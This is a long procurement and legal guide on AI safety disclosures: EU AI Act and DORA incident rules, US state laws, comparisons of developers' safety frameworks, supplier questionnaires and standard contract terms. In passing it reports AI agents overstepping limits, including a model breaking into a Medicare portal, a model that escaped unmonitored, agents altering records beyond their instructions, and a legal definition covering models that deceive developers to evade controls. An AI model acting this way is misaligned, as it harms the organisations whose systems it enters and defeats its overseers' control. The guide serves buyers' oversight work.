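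Buyers also have legal duties. The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026 before the Omnibus, requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. A buyer in this position must suspend use regardless of its contract terms, and it will have to pay for doing so if the contract includes a suspension fee.

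After a *serious incident*, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires this report as soon as the provider has established a link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

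The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for market surveillance authorities, which can then look for patterns. Article 73 does not require the provider to send copies of a report to other customers, so if an incident happened at one hospital, another hospital using the same product would have to wait for the authority to act or for an Article 20 notice.

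If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which discusses the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours. On that reading, a hospital that emails its supplier on Saturday and gets no reply could become responsible for preparing the supplier's report on Sunday. A buyer should check the final guidance before relying on the 24 hours, but either way it needs a contact at the supplier who answers at weekends.

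The same article can delay a repair. During an investigation, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A buyer that presses for an instant fix may be asking the vendor to break this rule, so it is safer to switch to the fallback and leave the faulty system unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, which predates the Omnibus, puts the fine for breaches by providers and deployers at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

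### Incident reports on the most capable models

Rules for the developers of the most capable models already apply. These developers must report serious incidents, and the safety and security chapter of the Code gives those that sign it a timetable. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the first report is due:

- within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
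- within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights;
- within ten days for a death;
- within 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final version within 60 days after that.

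Suppose the Medicare portal had belonged to a Portuguese agency and OpenAI had classed the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, so under this timetable its first report would have been due no later than 17 August, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to a national authority. The Code's incident rules do not require a developer to inform the organisation whose system its model entered.

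The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what the developer has done or plans to do, as far as the developer knows them. The analysis of causes, including any safeguards that failed, can come later. A buyer deciding whether to keep using the model would want almost exactly this information. Developers must also keep their records of an incident for at least five years, which is long enough to cover many contract disputes.

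Under these rules, customers mainly supply information. Signatories must help users and downstream providers report incidents to them, but have no matching duty to keep those users and providers informed. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The European Commission says that, since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require a developer to reduce a risk and to request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the developer. Customers do not take part in these talks and may first hear of them when the model's behaviour changes, so a notice clause should cover restrictions that a developer agrees to in talks with a regulator as well as those a regulator orders.

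### What financial firms must put in their contracts

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets out what banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025 and will normally cover an AI service delivered online.

Every such contract must require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The contract must include more terms if the service supports a *critical or important function*, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or interrupt its business. The supplier must then report any development that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. The contract must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition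 period to move elsewhere when the contract ends.

This duty clearly covers a suspension like that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It less clearly covers a stricter filter that sends some requests to an older model. If the service levels measure only availability, a model could answer every request badly and still meet them, so a bank that wants notice of such changes must also set service levels for answer quality. Article 30 would probably not require notice of a threshold crossing that leaves the service unchanged.

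The financial firm must make sure the contract includes these terms, and its supervisor can penalise it if they are missing, under rules that each member state sets. This helps the firm negotiate, because it can tell a reluctant supplier that it may not sign without them. The firm must also send its supervisor a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. A supplier's notice that arrives ten days later would not help it meet that deadline. Buyers outside finance can borrow the wording of Article 30, but they have to negotiate for it without a supervisor's backing.

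### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so deviating from it can break the law. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

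Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A buyer can read these reports before signing. Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a customer cannot get them from the state.

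The definition of a reportable incident leaves out much of what buyers worry about. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt.

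New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said it requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Her office gave the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November 2026. Enforcement may make developers report more reliably, but the reports will still go to the state. Illinois SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer deviated from its framework in a way that would not appear in any incident report, but this helps a buyer only if the buyer can read the findings.

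Customers have less to rely on at the federal level. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a customer could not sue a company for ignoring it. Federal agencies that want notices have to get them by contract, and the General Services Administration has drafted an AI clause for their purchases.

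### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must disclose, and to whom | Time allowed | Applies from | Maximum penalty | What a customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model developer, to authorities and downstream providers | Documents kept up to date; 14 days for follow-up questions under the Code | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Documentation, if it builds on the model |
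| AI Act, Article 25 | Component supplier, to the provider of a high-risk system | As their written agreement provides | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | Set by member states | Nothing directly |
| AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system, to distributors and deployers | No number of days | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | A warning that the system does not conform |
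| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer, to the provider and authorities | Without undue delay; immediately for a serious incident | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Nothing; the customer must report and suspend use |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to market surveillance authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | Set by member states | Nothing |
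| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office and national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2 August 2025, for signatories | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breach of the underlying legal duty | Published summaries only |
| DORA, Article 30 | Technology supplier, to the financial firm | As the contract provides | 17 January 2025 | Set by member states; falls on the financial firm | Notice of developments that threaten a critical service |
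| California SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services and the public | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Published frameworks and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer, to the state and the public | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Published safety information |
| White House accord | Six companies, under voluntary commitments | None | 29 September 2026 | None | Nothing it can enforce |

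### The "copy us in" term

A buyer can get the information in many of these reports through one contract term, which requires the supplier to send the buyer an edited version of any safety report it must file with an authority about a model or system the buyer uses. The supplier has already collected the facts, so the extra work is mostly deciding what to remove. The edited version would leave out other customers' names and any detail that would help an attacker, but keep the dates, the model, the harm and the supplier's response. The term should also cover later updates, because the first report may be incomplete.

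A developer follows the Code's timetable because it signed the Code, so it might argue that the law does not require a report in that particular form and that the words "must file" do not cover it. The term should therefore cover reports due under any law or any code the developer has joined, and set a time for sharing them, such as the same day as the filing. If an authority forbids the supplier to share a report, the supplier should say so as soon as it lawfully can and send the report when the ban ends.

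Suppliers may worry that a customer will use the report as evidence against them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. The contract can likewise provide that giving the buyer a copy of the report is not an admission. The buyer gives up little by agreeing, since it can still rely on the facts in the report.

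The term covers only reports the law requires, so it will miss most threshold crossings, many commercial withdrawals, and incidents like the Medicare break-in when they don't meet the legal definition. Even when a report is required, the buyer may not receive it until the legal deadline for reporting to the authority, and a buyer with an agent running unattended in its accounts cannot wait 15 days. In all these cases, the buyer needs a separate term that requires the supplier to notify it. A vendor will also need a flow-down clause that entitles it to copies of the developer's reports.

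## Asking for safety disclosures before signing

Most of the safety reports that the law requires never reach customers, so a buyer that wants the information has to ask for it. The best time is before it signs, while the supplier is still trying to win the business. The work has five steps:

1. Collect what the developer has published about the model, including its framework, the system card and any incident reports.
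2. Compare these documents with the events the buyer needs to hear about, and list the gaps.
3. Send the supplier written questions about the gaps.
4. Score the answers, giving the most weight to the items that matter for the planned use.
5. Attach the answers to the contract, so that the buyer can rely on them.

A buyer of a finished product has to request safety disclosures for the model inside it, so the buyer should first ask the vendor which model the product uses.

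### What the published frameworks cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, compares twelve developers' frameworks and can save a buyer much of the reading. All twelve described some form of accountability and a process for updates. Nine covered when or how often the developer tests its models, but only seven committed to testing in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. Amazon, Naver and xAI gave conditions for halting deployment but not development, Magic and NVIDIA did the reverse, and Cohere gave neither. METR's category for halting deployment concerns plans to deploy, so a buyer should check whether a developer's conditions also cover a model that customers already use.

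*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the same twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were sorted into four equally weighted groups. A criterion scored 0% if the framework did not mention it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail and 100% for the highest possible standard. Scores of 10% and 90% were also available. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments such as "we will".

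| Developer | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
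| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding benchmark. They also graded only the text of the frameworks, and a developer may do more or less than it has written. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, used broader evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. Anthropic has since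 replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

So a buyer shouldn't choose a supplier by these percentages. The quotations and explanations that the researchers published for every score are more useful, because a buyer can use them to ask about a developer's weak points. No developer reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. A buyer can use the last row of the table to respond to suppliers who claim that nobody in the industry can make a particular commitment. In governance, a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

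### Telling firm promises from intentions

A developer's framework suggests what the developer might agree to in a contract with the buyer, though it is not itself such a contract. A firm promise specifies who will do what, and when. The buyer also has to check that no exception elsewhere in the document cancels the promise.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains both firm commitments and looser statements. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the risks of its models. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". If an employee's report of a breach of the policy proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice", so customers cannot count on hearing about it.

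In the policy, Anthropic also promises either to keep to a Risk Report's description of a safeguard or to report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. A customer that relied on a safeguard described in January might not learn until July that Anthropic had changed it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears strict about models that reach the Critical level, requiring the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides what counts as adequate and whether it has met that standard. The framework also lets OpenAI relax safeguards after a rival's release, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would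 respond to Critical capabilities.

Words such as "expect" and "aim" need careful reading because they are not promises. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios, the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A customer that had planned to read the new rules first had no commitment to rely on.

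### When a framework changes during the contract

A developer can remove even a firm promise when it revises its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a pledge to pause if those measures weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted the commitment.

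Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and its own protection is weaker than theirs. The company remains free to pause in other circumstances and says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

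When Anthropic (2026) released the new version, it said it had made the change partly because its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For instance, its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It added that governments had acted slowly and that one company may be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, mention a further justification, which is that the company had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because doing so could force it into costly measures or a pause.

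The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust laboratories' safety promises at all. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will copy the change. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But they point out that a footnote in the old policy would have let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not meet similar standards. Anthropic also kept its existing protections. On balance, they prefer a company that is open about its limits to one that makes commitments it won't follow.

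Whichever side of that argument is right, buyers face the problem that Anthropic could drop its best-known promise without asking them. The revisions also came quickly. A buyer that signed a one-year contract on 1 February 2026 saw five new versions by 8 July. Most of the later changes were small, but Anthropic commits only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so a customer may have no time to react.

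A revision can also remove a subject a buyer cares about. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer refers to cyber operations, which the old policy listed as a capability under assessment. A buyer worried about agents breaking into systems would have to ask which other Anthropic document covers this, such as the compliance framework the company wrote to meet its legal duties.

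OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in similar ways. Before April 2025, the company's policy was not to release any model above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The April revision, version 2, allows the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It also moved persuasion, such as the use of models to manipulate political views, out of the framework and into OpenAI's usage rules. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach. The newer framework covers harmful manipulation, though OpenAI describes its work there as exploratory. After making material changes to the newer framework, OpenAI has up to 30 days to publish them.

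METR compared version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which sets capability levels for misuse, AI research and models that pursue their own goals. Stelling and colleagues found that the company relied heavily on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". On the day it signs, a buyer should check each developer's website for a newer version and note the version number so that the contract can specify it.

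### The written questions

In each question, the buyer should ask for a fact, a figure, a date or the name of a role. If the supplier did not build the model, it should mark which answers came from the developer and which it could not get. "We don't know" is a useful answer because it shows the buyer where information stops being passed on.

OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Those results don't describe the product on sale, so a buyer also needs results with the safeguards switched on.

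- Which model and version will we use, and which version of the developer's framework applies to it?
- Which risk thresholds has the developer set, and which has this model reached? Which could the developer not rule out?
- What did the developer measure, and what result would have counted as reaching the threshold?
- Who ran the tests, who paid them, and were the safeguards on?
- How often did the model act outside its instructions in tests that resemble our use?

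Buyers need to know whether a developer monitors the service they will use and what it does with the findings. The question "Do you monitor your models?" is too broad to establish this. The Next Web reported that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to updating its risk report on a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has reason to believe its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds. A serious incident could be such a reason, as could further training that changes the model's abilities. The company also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A buyer that intends to keep using the older model should ask whether anyone will keep that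 model's risk assessment current.

- What does the developer monitor on the route we will use, whether that is its own API, a cloud host or a vendor's product?
- What customer data does it keep for this purpose, for how long, and who can read it?
- Which events would make the developer reassess the model, and how soon would it finish?
- How often has it reassessed this model since release, and what did it change as a result?
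- What share of attacks got past the main safeguards in the latest test, and on what date?

**Governance.** At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They also need approval from the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if their case relies heavily on arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so a large buyer can ask to have its questions sent to that office.

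- Who can order a halt to the live service, and can that person be reached at night and at weekends?
- Who can overrule a recommendation to halt, and has anyone done so in the past year?
- Whom outside the company does the developer tell about a threshold crossing, a framework deviation or a safety incident? When does it tell customers?
- When has the developer failed to follow its own framework, and what did it do about it?
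- Under what conditions, including a competitor's behaviour, would it relax its safeguards?

Suppliers may resist the question about failures, but at least one developer has published such information. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed several requirements it had missed in the policy's first year. It had finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the risk minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so a buyer should ask whether a developer that missed a requirement changed its practices or the requirement itself.

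### Scoring two suppliers for two uses

Suppose a housing association is choosing between two fictional suppliers, Alder and Birch. It scores each answer from 0 to 3:

- 0 for no answer;
- 1 for a general statement or a link to a public policy;
- 2 for a specific answer;
- 3 for a specific answer that the supplier supports with evidence and agrees to attach to the contract.

It then multiplies each score by a weight. The weights for each use add up to 20, so the highest possible total is 60.

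At first the association wants a tool that helps staff draft letters to tenants. An employee checks every letter, so a strange sentence does little harm. But the letters contain personal details, and staff would lose time if the model changed or disappeared without warning. The association therefore gives the most weight to data retention and notice of changes. A year later it considers agents that would update tenants' records and book repairs without supervision. Now it worries most about an agent exceeding its instructions, and about learning too late that the same model has done so elsewhere.

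| Disclosure item | Weight for drafting | Weight for agents | Alder's score | Birch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and test results | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Who ran the tests | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Figures on unauthorised actions | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Customer data kept for monitoring | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Events that reopen an assessment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Who can halt and who can overrule | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
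| Incident notices to customers | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Notice of model changes and withdrawals | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total for drafting** | 20 | | **42** | **33** |
| **Total for agents** | | 20 | **22** | **47** |

Alder scores higher for drafting and Birch scores higher for agents, even though each supplier's answers are the same for both uses. Alder's full marks on customer data, for example, are worth 15 points for drafting but only 3 for agents.

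The association should also test how much the result depends on the weights it chose. If the letters contained no personal details, for example, it might move four of the five points for customer data to test results. Alder would then lead by only 38 to 37 for drafting. That gap is too small to justify choosing Alder, so the association could choose on price.

Some answers should rule a supplier out whatever its total score. Alder gave no figures on unauthorised actions, so the association should not let Alder's agents into its records, even if its other answers are excellent. Birch may be unsafe even with full marks. It might have disclosed, with good evidence, that its model exceeded its instructions in four out of a hundred test runs. That would earn a 3 for disclosure, but the association would still have to decide whether to accept that rate.

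Two people may interpret the same answer differently when scoring it. Stelling and colleagues had two further researchers review every score. A buyer can similarly have a technical specialist and a contract manager score the answers separately and then discuss any differences.

### Attaching the answers to the contract

Many contracts state that the signed document is the whole agreement, which can make it hard for a buyer to rely on an email from the sales team. The buyer's safety questions and the supplier's answers should therefore go into the contract as a schedule. The supplier should confirm that the answers are accurate on the day of signing and agree to correct any that later become wrong.

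That works well for facts, such as who ran a test or how long the developer keeps data. An answer about the future, such as "we would tell customers promptly", needs rewriting as a duty with a deadline. A vendor can reasonably limit its answers about the developer's conduct to what it knows after asking, but it should not limit answers about its own conduct in this way.

Suppliers may want to keep some answers confidential, especially test results that could help an attacker. The buyer can agree, as long as it can still share the answers with its auditors, insurers and regulators.

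A supplier may also refuse to put into the contract an answer it gave during the sale. The buyer should then lower the score for that answer and recalculate the total. If Birch refused to attach its answers on unauthorised actions and incident notices, each score would drop from 3 to 2, and its total for agents would drop from 47 to 37. Birch would still be well ahead of Alder, but the association would be giving Birch's agents access to its records based on two statements that Birch would not put in the contract.

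## Comparing suppliers' standard terms with published model clauses

Once the supplier has answered the buyer's questions, it will normally send its standard contract. The buyer should read this before proposing any clauses, because some of what it wants may already be there, and other terms may cancel what it adds. Many smaller buyers cannot negotiate, so the standard terms are all they will get. Published model clauses also help at this stage because they give the buyer wording to start from. The US government's clause is especially useful because it went through two public drafts, and suppliers' objections to them are on record.

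### OpenAI's agreement with business customers

The OpenAI Services Agreement covers the company's API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Section numbers below refer to the May 2025 version. The passages ConductAtlas quotes from the current version match the May 2025 text on leaving the agreement after a cut in functionality, on refunds and on indirect damages. A buyer should check the other points against the version it will sign.

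The May 2025 agreement does not require OpenAI to tell customers about a threshold crossing or a framework deviation. Section 16.1 makes OpenAI's service-specific terms, publication policy and usage policies part of the contract, but not its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI skipped a test that the framework requires, a customer would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the contract. The same section cancels any terms in a customer's purchase order, so a buyer cannot impose a notice duty on OpenAI by including one there, even if OpenAI does not object.

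OpenAI may update its services at any time. Under section 2.3, it will email the customer if an update "materially reduces" functionality, but it doesn't promise to do so before the update or by any deadline. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on 30 days' notice. Suppose OpenAI tightens a safety filter and emails its customers on Monday 2 November. A customer would have until the following Monday to find out how many of its tasks now fail, test another model and send its notice. Notices to the account's email address count as given when OpenAI sends them, so a customer could miss the deadline because its administrator is on holiday. OpenAI might also argue that a stricter filter does not materially reduce functionality, so it doesn't have to send the email.

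Leaving can also be expensive, because under section 11.3 any unpaid part of a minimum commitment falls due immediately when the agreement ends, unless the customer ends it "for cause". The agreement doesn't make clear whether leaving under section 2.3 counts as "for cause". If it doesn't, a customer that had paid $100,000 of a $240,000 commitment could owe the remaining $140,000 even though it left because OpenAI had made the service worse. A buyer with a minimum commitment should ask OpenAI to confirm in the order form that leaving under section 2.3 cancels the unpaid part.

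Customers have a similar right to leave if OpenAI materially weakens the security of its services, but this right is harder to use. Section 5.1 gives them five business days from the update and doesn't require OpenAI to tell them about it. The section covers "administrative, technical, or physical security features", such as access controls. A customer could argue that a filter against harmful requests is a technical security feature, but the wording doesn't clearly cover it.

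Section 5.2 entitles a customer to ask once a year for OpenAI's latest independent audit reports on its security policies and controls. These reports matter to a buyer worried about its data leaking. The section doesn't require an audit of whether OpenAI followed its safety framework, so a buyer who wants that assurance needs a separate term.

In section 8.2, OpenAI reserves the right to limit or suspend a customer's access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement, or if a "Security Emergency" requires it. The agreement defines a Security Emergency as risky use of the service by the customer or the customer's own users, so section 8.2 would not obviously apply if OpenAI discovered that a live model was exceeding its instructions for everyone. OpenAI would probably stop the model anyway and treat the stop as an update under section 2.3. The current version may be broader,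 since ConductAtlas's machine-written summary describes the third ground as "necessity to prevent harm". The definition of a Security Emergency is among those a buyer most needs to check.

OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer before a suspension under section 8.2, to keep the suspension narrow in a Security Emergency, and to restore access once the customer fixes the problem. If a government orders the interruption, section 16.9 frees OpenAI from liability for it. The same section leaves payment obligations in place, so a customer with a minimum commitment might have to keep paying for a model it couldn't use.

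OpenAI's one general warranty, in section 12.1, is that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. The agreement defines documentation broadly, as any documentation that OpenAI gives the customer or makes public. A buyer could argue that this includes a system card, and that a model which performs much worse than its card breaches the warranty. OpenAI could reply that a system card reports test results rather than describing the product. The buyer can avoid this argument by naming the card and its date in the order form. Even if the buyer won, the liability cap in section 14.2 would normally limit its recovery to what it had paid in the previous twelve months.

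OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions an agent takes on their behalf and for providing suitable oversight. This is reasonable if the customer knows how the agent tends to fail. But OpenAI waited months to publish some of its findings about misbehaving models, and the terms don't require it to send such findings to customers. A customer could therefore be responsible for records its agent altered, even though OpenAI already knew that the same model had altered records elsewhere.

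The order form is the best place for any safety terms a buyer negotiates. It ranks above every other document listed in section 16.2, and OpenAI's later changes to the agreement don't normally apply to an order form that both parties signed before they heard of the change. Customers who order through an automated web page don't get this protection. Even with a signed order form, new terms apply to any feature launched after signing as soon as the customer uses it, so they might apply to the next model. The Service terms also prevail over the customer's "Agreement" if the two conflict. The order form should therefore state that its safety terms take precedence and cover later models.

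### Anthropic's terms and a promise from Google

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are shorter and give the customer less to enforce, but they make the contract easier to end. A customer may end it at any time by giving notice. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, but can end the contract immediately if it believes the law prohibits the service. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* dates the terms to 17 June 2025, before the suspension of Fable 5 and the incidents of 2026.

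Like OpenAI's agreement, Anthropic's terms contain no promise to tell customers when a model crosses a threshold or the company deviates from its safety framework. They incorporate Anthropic's usage policy, its list of supported regions and several other documents, but don't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and doesn't warrant that they will be accurate or uninterrupted. It also gives no equivalent of OpenAI's warranty that the service will follow its documentation.

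Anthropic may suspend all or part of the service on several grounds:

- a risk to, or an attack on, its services;
- a breach of its rules by the customer or the customer's users;
- a legal prohibition, or a material increase in the cost of providing the service;
- the loss of another company's product that Anthropic needs to provide access.

The third of these would have covered the government's order against Fable 5, but it would also allow Anthropic to suspend a model that had only become expensive to run. A finding that a model is dangerous to other people isn't clearly a risk "to" Anthropic's services. So neither company's terms clearly cover a developer stopping its own live model because of what the model might do. A supplier also has reason to want a clearer clause, since its right to stop the model would not depend on a strained reading of the terms.

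Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but sets no deadline. It accepts no liability for the consequences and excludes the cost of buying a substitute. A customer that had to buy from another supplier at short notice during the 18 days without Fable 5 could not have claimed the extra cost under these terms. ConductAtlas found a similar one-sided right to suspend in the terms of 250 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

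Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate any model as a "Covered Model" and then keep and review a customer's data for safety, even if it had promised that customer zero retention. A buyer that negotiated zero retention for an older model would need to check each new model's designation before its staff switch to it. Anthropic also offers programmes that give approved customers restricted models and functions. It can change or end a customer's access with whatever notice the programme's own terms provide, "if any". Customers have the least protection with preview versions, for which Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever is less.

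When customers use Claude through a cloud host, Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the host's platform and warns that changes to it may materially affect the service. If the model stops, these customers also have to find out whether Anthropic or the host stopped it to know which contract to check.

Google makes a promise similar to OpenAI's. In a passage that ConductAtlas quotes, it agrees to notify a customer of any change that materially reduces a service's features. This could cover a restricted function, but it would not cover a threshold crossing that does not change the features.

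Standard terms can also change while a buyer is relying on them. Anthropic may update its terms by posting a new version, which takes effect after 30 days, or immediately if the update is because of a change in the law. A buyer that relies on any of these terms should save a dated copy when it signs.

### The US government's clause

Large buyers can write their own terms, and the largest is the US federal government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy from, spent much of 2026 drafting clause 552.239-7001 for AI purchases. The clause mainly covers the protection of government data, but it also sets firm deadlines for notices about the model.

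GSA released the first public draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). GSA issued the draft in a routine update of its standing contracts and gave suppliers very little time to comment. The clause was to go into every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It also banned AI components that non-US entities had made or controlled, according to Mondaq's comparison of the versions (2026). That would have caused trouble for any vendor whose product included a foreign open-source component.

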